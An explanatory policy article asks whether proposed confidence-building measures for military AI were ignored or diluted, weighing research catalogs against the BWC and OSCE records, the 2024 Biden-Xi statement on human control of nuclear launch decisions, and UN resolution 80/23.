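# Were proposed AI confidence-building measures ignored, or adopted in diluted form?

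## What are confidence-building measures, and which were proposed for AI?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, by which states share information, communicate or restrain themselves so that rivals are less likely to misread them. The practice developed during the Cold War, and the term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to tell one another about major military activities and to let one another observe them. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed similar steps for artificial intelligence, including crisis hotlines, shared records of accidents and a pledge that humans will control every nuclear launch. The proposals range from publishing a policy paper to an agreement among nuclear powers, so judging whether governments ignored or diluted them first requires knowing what researchers proposed and to whom.

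In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders. Neither side gave up any weapons under the agreement, and both used the line during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

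States that sign an arms control treaty agree not to build, field or use some weapon. A CBM usually changes what each side knows about the other without limiting their arsenals. Puscas (2022), in an earlier *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that CBMs cannot replace treaties and need not hold back a country's development of AI. The distinction is not always clear. The Vienna Document of 1999, a European agreement that diplomats class as a CBM, restricted how often states could hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops. Some CBMs are also signed agreements, so legal form alone does not separate them from treaties.

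A general statement of principle, such as a promise to use AI responsibly, commits a state to a value but gives its rivals little information about how, for example, its drones will behave in a disputed strait. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre nevertheless included the promotion of norms among their CBMs. They argued that officials can cite such statements when they press their own bureaucracy for safer systems, and that other states may follow the example. They added that principles are unconvincing when a state plainly acts against them. Writing later about uncrewed systems, CNAS (2024) argued more strictly that a declaration alone does not establish a norm, which has to grow out of a shared understanding of how to behave.

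A group of governmental experts on outer space, which reported to the UN General Assembly in 2013, set out questions that can be used to distinguish a measure from a principle. Puscas reprints them: who should carry out the measure, what exactly should they do, when, and who will be able to confirm that they did it? All of these can be answered for a hotline, whereas "responsible use" doesn't specify an act that anyone could confirm. A pledge that a human will make every launch decision falls somewhere in between. It rules out a particular kind of machine, but outsiders would struggle to check that no such machine exists.

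### The catalogs

The case for applying CBMs to AI rests on the difficulty of telling whether an attack was deliberate. If an autonomous ship fired on another navy's vessel, Horowitz and Scharre pointed out, the victim would not know whether political leaders had ordered the attack or a machine had misjudged the situation. Human crews cause the same doubt, but a crew can interpret an instruction such as "defend our claims without starting a war", whereas software follows the rules its programmers gave it, even in situations nobody foresaw.

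Four published catalogs propose confidence-building measures for AI that states or companies could adopt. The earliest is closer to an argument than a list. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the foreign policy journal *Orbis*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) reasoned that armed forces had little combat experience with AI, so no state could be certain how it changed the unwritten rules of war. They thought international dialogue that borrowed from the Cold War could help states learn faster, but warned that those older measures would probably fail unless they were adapted to present conditions.

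In a January 2021 paper, Horowitz and Scharre described thirteen possible measures for policymakers, with the drawbacks of each. Horowitz had worked in the Pentagon's policy office, and Scharre had led the group that drafted its directive on autonomy in weapons. The paper followed workshops in Washington, Oxford, Stanford and online. Four of the measures were broad (norms, expert exchanges, talks between armed forces, a code of conduct), seven dealt with unreliable or unpredictable systems, and two concerned nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre called the ideas "preliminary concepts" and said that they were not specifically advocating any of them, so a government that did not adopt one was not, strictly speaking, refusing a recommendation. On the day the paper appeared, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) took the subject to the incoming president in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, *How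 Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*.

The next catalog, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), covered foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Published in August 2023, it contains the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. UN talks on autonomous weapons largely leave out foundation models, because a text generator is not obviously a weapon. Private firms build most of these models, so the participants proposed measures that either companies or governments could carry out. The co-authors, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face writing in a personal capacity,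 cautioned that the measures were not equally feasible.

In July 2024 UNIDIR published Puscas's report for UN member states. It contains ten suggestions, each with one or two ways to carry it out, and she described the list as "not prescriptive". States reacted to this catalog, which sets it apart from the others. At a workshop in late May 2024, delegates from every UN regional group scored the suggestions from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact.

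The two ways of promoting national AI strategies had the highest average scores for acceptability (3.7 and 3.6) but scored lower for impact (3.3 and 3.2). Agreement on principles for especially dangerous uses, for instance in a joint declaration, scored higher for impact (3.6) than for acceptability (3.2). Puscas thought the political commitment in such a document might explain the gap. A new UN expert group on CBMs for AI had the lowest acceptability score, 2.5. She treats the scores as illustrative because the participants did not speak for the whole UN membership, and differences of a few tenths in a small survey are weak evidence. Still, the delegates gave lower acceptability scores to the proposals that would have bound them or created a new institution, and those are the proposals one would expect to be weakened before adoption.

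These four catalogs did not arrive at the same ideas independently. Horowitz co-wrote two of them, CNAS staff joined the 2023 workshop, and Shoker and colleagues drew on Horowitz's work, as did Puscas.

### The baseline list

Eleven measures from these texts make up the baseline list, against which one can test what governments later did.

| No. | Measure | Request | Addressed to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
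| 1 | Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Agree that a human takes every launch decision | Nuclear-armed states | Horowitz and Scharre |
| 2 | Crisis hotlines | Open a line for clarifying who or what caused an escalation | Rival governments | Shoker and colleagues; Horowitz and Scharre |
| 3 | Incident sharing | Report dangerous AI failures and misuse to a common database or body | Governments and AI developers | Shoker and colleagues; Puscas |
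| 4 | Published national policies on military AI | Publish principles, strategies and approval procedures | Governments, chiefly defence ministries | Horowitz and Scharre; Shoker and colleagues; Puscas |
| 5 | Shared testing standards | Agree on what counts as adequate testing, or exchange good practice | Militaries and technical experts | Horowitz and Scharre; Shoker and colleagues; Puscas |
| 6 | Rules and markings for encounters between autonomous vehicles | Agree on rules of the road; signal a vehicle's degree of autonomy | Militaries | Horowitz and Scharre; Puscas (rules only) |
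| 7 | Official and expert dialogue | Hold regular talks between armed forces and between scholars | Militaries and academics | Horowitz and colleagues; Horowitz and Scharre; Puscas |
| 8 | Model and system cards | Publish a model's intended uses, limits and test results | AI developers, including those who supply militaries | Shoker and colleagues |
| 9 | Content provenance and watermarks | Make AI-generated material traceable to its source | AI developers; states, for their own output | Shoker and colleagues |
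| 10 | Joint red teaming and tabletop exercises | Probe models together and rehearse crises | AI developers and governments | Shoker and colleagues |
| 11 | Sharing of datasets and evaluations | Exchange material for testing whether models refuse dangerous requests | AI developers | Shoker and colleagues |

Some rows merge several proposals. For item 4, Horowitz and Scharre wanted militaries to publicise their principles and testing procedures, while Shoker and colleagues suggested naming the officials who approve worrisome capabilities. Puscas asked states without a national AI strategy to write one, though such a strategy need not concern the armed forces. Item 6 combines two measures that Horowitz and Scharre listed separately, an agreement on encounters and a system of markings.

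The list also omits some measures. Horowitz and Scharre discussed closing certain areas to autonomous systems and keeping nuclear weapons off crewless bombers and submarines. Puscas suggested the unpopular UN expert group and more openness about legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons. Adding these would change the total.

The nuclear proposal covers only the decision to launch. It would forbid a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically once an attack has killed the leadership, but would not by itself stop a military from using AI to interpret radar data or advise a president. Horowitz and Scharre conceded that a dead hand makes strategic sense for a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, because leaders who are certain of retaliation feel less pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning. The Soviet Perimeter system was reportedly semi-automatic for this reason. Horowitz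 and Scharre thought cheating would do little harm, because most states would sign only if the pledge already matched their practice. That also means a state could comply without changing its practice.

The proposed rules for autonomous vehicles are more demanding. Horowitz and Scharre modelled them on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet governments regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their navies. Foreign observers cannot inspect a drone's code, but they could see whether it followed a rule by watching what it does. Without an agreement, a state could announce its own rule, for instance that its autonomous ships will fire only when fired upon. Such agreements have a mixed record. The United States and China signed two on air and maritime encounters, in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between them continued.

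Paint, lights or a radio signal could show how autonomous a vehicle is, but these markings need not match its software. A rival should therefore believe them only when the side using them gains from telling the truth.

Participants at the 2023 workshop discussed hotlines with a recent failure in mind. That February, after a Chinese spy balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues concluded that a hotline may work only if the parties share some view of the danger. Participants also wanted a database of AI incidents, similar to the existing public ones but limited to international security. They thought a multilateral body might have to run it, much as computer emergency response teams handle cyberattacks. They did not settle what would count as an incident, why anyone would report one, or how to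 protect trade secrets and users' privacy.

Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that testing standards have a drawback, because a rival that learns to test its weapons well ends up with weapons that work. Each state would have to decide whether it fears reliable enemy weapons more than accident-prone ones.

Some published policies and dialogue predated the CNAS paper, so a government could satisfy either item by continuing what it was already doing. The Pentagon adopted its AI principles in early 2020, about a year before the paper, and unofficial talks between experts from different countries (diplomats call them Track II) were already under way when Horowitz and Scharre listed them.

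Items 8 to 11 are mainly for AI developers to carry out. A system card is a document in which a developer describes what a model is for, where it fails and what testers found. For defence uses, Shoker and colleagues wanted the card to cover the risk that operators rely too heavily on the system, so that outsiders could make sense of the system's behaviour after an accident. They cited the *USS Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Its Aegis combat system had at first misidentified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged the plane to be civilian, but he trusted Aegis more and did not pass his assessment on. Outsiders can seldom verify system cards, and a state or its suppliers may have reasons to overstate or understate what a model can do.

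Provenance records document a file's origin, and watermarks are hidden marks in AI-generated material. Both could help governments recognise fakes such as the March 2022 video that showed President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Participants suggested that states commit, even unilaterally, to using these techniques in their own diplomatic and security work. However, paraphrasing can remove watermarks from text, and ordinary image compression can remove some of them from pictures.

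Shoker and colleagues proposed that developers and governments jointly run red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated crisis. They named UNIDIR and NATO's cyber defence centre as possible hosts. The NATO centre's 2022 exercise had drawn more than two thousand specialists from 32 countries. Under item 11, companies would exchange data for training and testing models to refuse harmful requests, including requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. American export rules limit how much of that material a company may pass to foreigners, so the participants suggested starting with information that is public but hard to find.

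They also observed that some of their suggestions were already becoming consumer protections, and that much of the remaining work was to persuade governments and firms that the measures were valuable for international security. A law that requires a company to publish a system card for its customers can therefore match item 8 almost word for word, even if the legislators who passed it were not thinking about rival states.

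## When is a proposal ignored, diluted or adopted?

Governments take up a proposal when they do something that matches it in whole or in part, though the match may be a coincidence. Praising a proposal without acting on it is not uptake. Governments have ignored a proposal if none of them has taken it up, and adopted it if they have done what it asked. They have diluted it if their uptake is narrower, vaguer or less binding than the proposal asked, or if fewer of the relevant states have joined.

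Whether a proposal counts as diluted depends on how much it asked for. A defence ministry asked to publish its AI principles can comply fully by putting a document online. If only five of the nine nuclear-armed states made a launch pledge proposed for all nine, the proposal would count as diluted, even though the pledge would be a far greater diplomatic achievement than the published principles.

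### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that governments did nothing that researchers proposed. One measure that partly matches a proposal is enough to refute it. The weak form is that governments did something, but none of it works as proposed. To refute that, there must be a measure that the intended states have joined and are carrying out.

The strong form does not appear in any of the catalogs, and it is hard to find anyone who defends it in print. Puscas came closest in 2024, when she wrote that there had been "no advanced conversations at the multilateral level" about what CBMs for AI might look like. But she was describing talks among many states, and in the same report she called the spread of national defence strategies for AI an incipient form of CBM. Four months earlier, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed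 by AI-Military Integration*, had described a "wave of global AI commitments". Their examples from 2023 included the US Political Declaration, a Chinese initiative on AI governance and an agreement between Biden and Xi to start government talks on AI. Most of these were promises or plans to talk, but they are enough to refute the strong form.

The weak form has more support, though nobody states it so absolutely. Horowitz, who co-wrote two of the catalogs, and Kahn come close in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. They wrote after the REAIM summit of February 2026 that armed forces were fielding AI under haphazard policies or none, and that nobody could enforce the documents the summits produced. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) reviewed the diplomacy of 2025 in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm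 International Peace Research Institute. They found that many discussions were still exploratory, with states agreeing on terms and listing concerns when they could have been devising concrete remedies. Neither work goes through the proposed measures one by one.

"Works" is also ambiguous. It can mean that states are carrying out a measure, or that the measure has made rivals less likely to misread each other. The second is much harder to show, because the evidence would consist largely of crises that did not happen. States can count the first, and have done so for older CBMs since the 1980s.

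### How states count older measures

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange yearly reports, known as CBM returns, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about one another's laboratories. Governments send the returns to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, a small office in Geneva, by 15 April each year. Each return covers the previous calendar year and reports on research centres and defence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication practices, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025).

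The unit received 106 returns in 2023, according to Richard Guthrie's report from a BWC meeting, *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025). In 2024 it received a record 113, from about 60% of the 187 parties at the time. By 12 September 2025, 108 of 189 parties (57%) had reported, and the unit expected the year's total to beat the record.

Those percentages use one counting rule among several. In August 2025 the unit's chief gave the parties a fuller breakdown, which survives in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). With his figures and the unit's, the same reporting system yields these results:

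| What counts as taking part | Parties | Share of 189 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one return since 1987 | 154 | 81% |
| A return in 2025, by 12 September | 108 | 57% |
| A return in 2025, by the April deadline | 67 | 35% |
| A return in each of the six years from 2020 to 2025 | 63 | 33% |
| A return in 2025 that the public can read, by mid-August | about 36 | 19% |

It is accurate to say either that four in five parties take part or that only one in three does so every year. The unit's own definition of regular reporting, at least three returns in five years, would give another figure.

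All of these rules count the returns governments send, whether or not anyone reads them. At a workshop in late 2024 the unit polled about 60 of the officials who handle the BWC for their governments. Only 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' returns, while 59% said they rarely or never did. The 7% is about four people, so the exact figure means little, but the returns exist to inform other states and most of these officials were not using them. Shearer, Potter and colleagues concluded in *BWC confidence building measures* that low participation, doubts about accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access had all limited the system's value. Puscas pointed out that a government may declare no major changes in a year when its biotechnology industry has advanced a great deal. The parties last revised the forms in 2011, and only slightly. CBW Events reported that they were still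 negotiating changes in August 2026.

Cyber security provides a second case, with higher formal participation but less substance. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 participating states include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, adopted eleven CBMs on cyber conflict in 2013 and five more in 2016. According to OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*, the measures are non-binding, but all 57 states made a political commitment to them.

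More than a decade after the first set of measures, it is still much easier to learn which of the 57 states signed than what each one does. An OSCE infographic on 2015 and 2016 gave the share of states implementing at least one measure, so a state that only named a contact officer counted the same as one that carried out all sixteen. According to an OSCE timeline, ministers agreed in 2017 to concentrate on implementation. The OSCE secretariat also began running communications checks on the network of national contact points to see whether anyone answers. These checks are better evidence than a list of names, and would suit an AI hotline just as well. *Cyber confidence building measures*, a study by the Berlin think tank interface, found that research on how states implement such measures remains limited and that comparisons between regions are especially scarce.

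### Six tests

The BWC and the OSCE each need six separate tests, for content, participation, commitment, operation, durability and influence, because a single percentage would combine questions that have different answers.

The content test compares the act that researchers proposed with the act in the official text. In June 2025, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision on nuclear use, in a report that Bruun and colleagues summarise. His appeal passes this test because it is almost exactly the first measure on the baseline list, but it fails most of the other tests because he cannot commit any of those states. National defence strategies would fail the content test as a response to the hotline proposal because, as Puscas observed, they open no channel between adversaries and leave unclear how states would manage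 an incident.

Which states participate matters more than how many. At the 2026 A Coruña summit, 35 states endorsed the final document, compared with about sixty at each of the two earlier summits, according to Horowitz and Kahn. Neither the United States nor China was among the 35, so the document fails on participation for any danger that arises between those two, however many other states endorse it. The OSCE's cyber measures meet the participation requirement for Russia and the United States, but they do nothing for relations with China, which is not a member. A hotline needs only the two states whose rivalry it addresses.

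Commitments vary in how firmly and how precisely they bind a state. Lacking the force of law should not by itself count against a CBM, since much of its appeal is that it is voluntary. Shoker and colleagues noted in 2024 that CBMs demand little trust at the outset, and that states can revoke them in protest at a competitor's behaviour. A commitment should be compared with the firmness and precision that the proposal asked for. BWC returns are precise, because a government knows which six forms to complete and by what date. The General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons is imprecise. A year earlier the Assembly had ordered two days of consultations on the subject, but Bruun and colleagues report that the 2025 resolution specified no further activity and encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges".

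A measure passes the operation test when someone is carrying it out and others can tell. The outer-space experts whose questions Puscas reprints asked separately about carrying out each action and about demonstrating it. During its invasion of Ukraine, Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, under a data exchange that dates from the Cold War. This exchange passes the test because American officials could see that the messages were arriving, and Shoker and colleagues cite it as a source of reassurance when many people feared nuclear escalation. The 35 BWC parties that have never submitted a return fail the test, although the convention's review conferences have repeatedly called on every party to report. Pledges of restraint are hard to assess this way because if a state promises never to build an automatic launch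 system and no such system appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the promise had any effect.

A measure is durable if it survives a change of government. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against the next one in 2025. Bruun and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the new administration, along with geopolitical tension and objections to the text. The reversal shows how quickly support for a CBM can lapse, although a vote is not itself a CBM. The missile notices meet this test, since they have outlasted the Soviet Union. It is too early to judge the measures that governments agreed in 2026.

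Influence is the hardest of the six to judge because it concerns causes. Dates can rule it out, as they do for the Pentagon's AI principles, which predate the CNAS paper, but dates alone cannot establish it. In his June 2025 report, Guterres recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI, and about five months later the General Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. Bruun and colleagues say only that this decision "aligns with" his recommendations. The resolution offers better evidence, since it convenes the exchanges so that states can discuss his report's conclusions. But the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both this resolution and the earlier one that commissioned the report, and they may have wanted such talks from the start. A drafter naming the proposal as a source would settle the question, and so would distinctive wording that the official text could only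 have taken from it.

The tests on content, participation and commitment show whether governments diluted a proposal. The tests on operation and durability show whether a measure adopted on paper is also carried out in practice. The influence test helps show whether the researchers deserve credit. If a government opened an AI hotline entirely for its own reasons, it would have adopted the measure, but not because researchers proposed it. How many tests a measure must pass to count as adopted is a matter of judgement, and that choice affects the scores.

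### Easy promises

Even perfect compliance with an AI measure by every state that joined it would not necessarily be impressive, for a reason that George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, a 1996 article in *International Organization*. They were answering scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states mostly keep their agreements even when nobody punishes violations. These scholars blamed most lapses on unclear texts and weak administrative capacity, and thought enforcement mattered little. Downs and his co-authors accepted that compliance was high but disputed the conclusions the others drew from it.

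Their argument rests on the "depth" of an agreement, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done otherwise. A government that promises to keep a tariff at 10%, when it would have chosen 10% anyway, has made a promise with no depth and will certainly keep it. In a deeper agreement the states can gain more together, but each also gains more by cheating while the rest comply. If a state gains G(d) by cheating on an agreement of depth d and expects punishment P, it complies only as long as G(d) is no larger than P. When P is close to zero, only very shallow agreements will hold, and governments that foresee this will not sign anything deeper.

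Compliance with the resulting treaties would be near-perfect, with hardly any punishment, because governments had selected the promises that were easy to keep. Their record on those promises is poor evidence of how they would treat harder ones, so it does not show that enforcement is unnecessary.

CBMs are open to this argument because states face almost no punishment for breaking them. Horowitz and Scharre themselves expected most signatories of a launch pledge to be following it already. Horowitz and Kahn describe the REAIM documents as typically containing common-sense commitments, such as using AI in ways that comply with international humanitarian law. States already have to obey that law. A proposal can therefore pass the tests on content, participation and operation without any government changing what it does.

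The biological record fits the theory less well. Filling in six forms a year is little work for a government, yet in 2024 about 40% of the parties did not do it. Lack of capacity, which Chayes and Chayes emphasised, helps to explain this. Of the officials polled in 2024, 49% said they needed guidance or significant assistance to prepare a return. The support unit has run 55 training activities since 2022, and the number of parties that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. But the unit concentrates on states that have asked for help or shown interest, so the newcomers may have been willing all along. Puscas wrote that unwillingness was recognised as a bigger and more persistent obstacle than lack of capacity.

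Researchers can also try to measure whether a promise changed what governments did. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that governments that had formally accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting current payments were less likely to impose such restrictions than governments that had not. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the governments that accepted the rule were largely those already disposed to comply, which is the selection problem again. Evidence of depth therefore requires knowing what each government was doing before it joined and comparing it with similar governments that stayed out. When a measure's only relevant parties are two or three great powers, there are hardly any similar governments to compare them with.

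A better reply for CBMs is that Downs and his co-authors had in mind agreements on matters such as trade and arms, where each side is tempted to cheat while the other complies. Many CBMs deal with misunderstanding instead, and a shallow promise can be valuable there, so low depth is not a reason to dismiss such a measure. Notifying a rival of a missile test takes very little effort and leaves the test unchanged, but it can keep the rival from mistaking the test for an attack, which would harm both sides.

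The reply holds only when both sides want clarity. The Chinese military declined Lloyd Austin's call after the 2023 balloon incident, though answering would have taken almost no effort. A government may see an advantage in leaving its rival uncertain. Even a telephone line is then a deep commitment in Downs's sense, because answering it would mean giving up that advantage.

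## Did Biden and Xi adopt the proposal on nuclear launch decisions?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is close to the first measure on the baseline list, Horowitz and Scharre's suggestion that nuclear-armed states agree to have a human make every launch decision. The presidents accepted most of this measure, but they spoke for only two of the nine nuclear-armed states. A year later, none of the nine voted for a UN resolution calling for human control of nuclear command systems, which left it unclear whether the United States and China still stood by the statement.

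### What the sentence covers

The Reuters report *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024) described an agreement, but the White House said only that the presidents had affirmed the need to maintain human control. Affirming a need is slightly weaker than promising to meet it. The word "maintain" also implies that both countries already had human control, so neither had to change anything to comply.

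The White House did not define "human control". Suppose a leader switches on a fully automatic version of the Soviet Perimeter system during a crisis, and it launches missiles hours later because the capital has stopped responding. The leader could claim to have controlled the decision by choosing the launch conditions in advance. Horowitz and Scharre's proposal that a human make each launch decision makes that claim harder to defend.

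"The decision to use" is one step in a longer sequence. Before a president decides, sensors must detect a possible attack, people or software must judge whether it is real, and staff must prepare options. Afterwards, someone must transmit the order, and a crew or a machine must carry it out. The systems for all this are known as nuclear command, control and communications. A government could hand most of this work to software and still comply with the Lima sentence, as long as a person made the decision.

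The software could still lead that person to choose badly. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a January 2026 analysis from a Singapore school of international studies, describes several ways this might happen. Developers have little data for training nuclear warning systems, so a system that does well in simulations may struggle in real operations. An enemy could corrupt the training data so that the system overlooks a particular threat, and people might not notice until a crisis. Operators under pressure may also trust a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's, as the commander near the *USS Vincennes* trusted its Aegis system in 1988.

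The launch proposal had these same gaps, so they do not make the statement a diluted version of it. The two presidents did not adopt the separate suggestion about crewless bombers and submarines.

The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, so it is broader than its reputation suggests and covers any automatic launch system, including one that follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning. The White House's next sentence says the leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". This is a general principle that no outsider could check.

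### How the two governments reached it

The United States, Britain and France had already gone further in 2022, when they committed to human control over some of the steps before and after the decision. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the UN on behalf of all three, repeats the commitment to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" includes warning and advice, and "executing" includes the transmission of orders. However, each government decides for itself which actions are critical, and "involvement" could mean as little as an officer reviewing a program's output.

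The Lima sentence was therefore narrower than existing US policy, but it was new for China. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a radio report from Lima, described it as the first time China had made such a statement. Earlier US efforts to spread the idea had been less successful. The United States dropped a sentence on nuclear weapons from its own Political Declaration in 2023, and earlier in 2024 China declined to endorse the document of the REAIM summit in Seoul, which also contained a sentence on nuclear weapons.

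After the meeting, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, Sullivan, 2024). Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese. He said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had a year earlier at Woodside, the presidents' previous summit.

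Sullivan also acknowledged that the statement changed little in practice. Asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not believe that anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. He saw a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he told the reporters, adding that a simple proposition was a good place to start. In the terms that Downs and his co-authors used, this was a promise with almost no depth. The American negotiators knew this, but they valued getting China to make a joint statement on the subject.

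It therefore matters whether China actually made the affirmation. The wording comes from the White House's readout, its own summary of the meeting, which China need not have agreed to. Sullivan said that the point would appear as an agreement "in our readout". Better evidence of Chinese consent came in 2025, when UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 attributed the affirmation to both countries and quoted the White House's phrase. China could have contested that paragraph. In the same session, its delegate announced votes against four individual paragraphs of a Japanese text on nuclear disarmament, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript that may contain errors. Nobody forced a separate vote on the paragraph about Lima.

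It is harder to establish whether researchers influenced the statement. The CNAS paper came out almost four years earlier, and Chinese and American experts had discussed military AI in unofficial dialogues that could have carried the idea to Beijing. But Sullivan credited neither the paper nor the dialogues. He traced the work on AI risk to the 2023 Woodside summit, which also led to the government talks in Geneva the following year. The phrase "human control" is too common to trace to a particular source. American officials had a fuller formula of their own by 2022, and the three allies described it as a long-standing commitment. American officials therefore probably did not need the CNAS paper to think of the Lima sentence, though years of expert discussion may have made the idea easier for China to accept.

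### Resolution 80/23

In July 2025 Mexico began consulting other governments on a resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-sponsored the draft, according to the UN General Assembly's library record. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes on drafts before the full Assembly does, approved the text on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

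In the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that these systems will stay under human control and will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. It also asks them to explain how they put this into practice and to inform "relevant forums" voluntarily, as far as national security allows. The Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures on the subject, which it placed on its agenda for 2026. Despite the word "demands", the resolution is not legally binding.

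The Assembly thus asked for much more than Biden and Xi had affirmed, and more than Horowitz and Scharre had proposed:

| Text | Intended or supporting states | What it asks or promises | Does it reach warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS proposal, 2021 | All nuclear-armed states | Agree that a human takes every launch decision | No |
| Allied commitment, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes, where a government deems them critical |
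| Lima statement, 2024 | United States, China | Affirm the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed | Keep human control and oversight of the whole command system; publish doctrine | Yes |

Mexico had softened the draft to win support. Its delegate stressed that the text created no new mechanism and cost nothing. Egypt voted in favour but complained that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition and that nuclear-armed states "still elected to turn their back", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. Switzerland also supported the text but thought it neglected the specifics of human control in the nuclear field and was vague about the follow-up.

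The nine votes against came from the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan were among those that abstained.

### Did the votes show a retreat?

Disarmament campaigners Bjertén and Varella (2025) wrote in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that the opposition and abstentions of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies signalled "grave danger". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, an article for the Arms Control Association, linked the American vote to President Trump's aim of global dominance in AI.

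Klare's reading has some support. In the same session, the United States opposed a wider resolution on military AI, though it had voted for a similar one in 2024. In its *Explanation of vote*, it said it did so because the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It added that it welcomed engagement with other nations outside the UN.

But this does not explain the nuclear vote very well. The nuclear resolution was new, so the United States had no earlier vote in favour to reverse. Britain and France also opposed it, although they had not joined the American vote against the wider text. Speaking for all three in their joint statement, France gave a different reason, that the text did not sufficiently reflect the possible benefits of AI. In the next sentence, it restated the three countries' commitment to human control, in the wording that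 goes beyond the Lima statement. A government that wanted to abandon that principle would be unlikely to repeat it while voting against the resolution.

The three allies' complaint about balance is not a wholly convincing reason to vote no. The resolution mentions one benefit of AI, its potential use in verifying disarmament. Australia made a similar criticism but voted in favour, describing the text as support for the existing commitments of China, France, Britain and the United States. Japan cited the balance between risks and opportunities and abstained. The three allies may have disliked the request to publish doctrine, or the prospect of annual debates on their command systems, more than they said.

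Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), compiled by a disarmament campaign that follows the committee, lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia as requesting votes on the text or parts of it. Delegations voted separately on two paragraphs, one describing technical weaknesses of AI, such as malfunction, intrusion and misleading outputs, and the other putting the subject on the next year's agenda. In the Assembly, each paragraph received 104 votes in favour, 14 fewer than the whole resolution. Delegations did not vote separately on the demand for human control or on the paragraph citing Biden and Xi.

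This is consistent with an objection to the surrounding text but does not prove one. States that plan to reject a resolution have little reason to contest individual paragraphs, and a recorded vote against human control would have embarrassed governments that say they support it.

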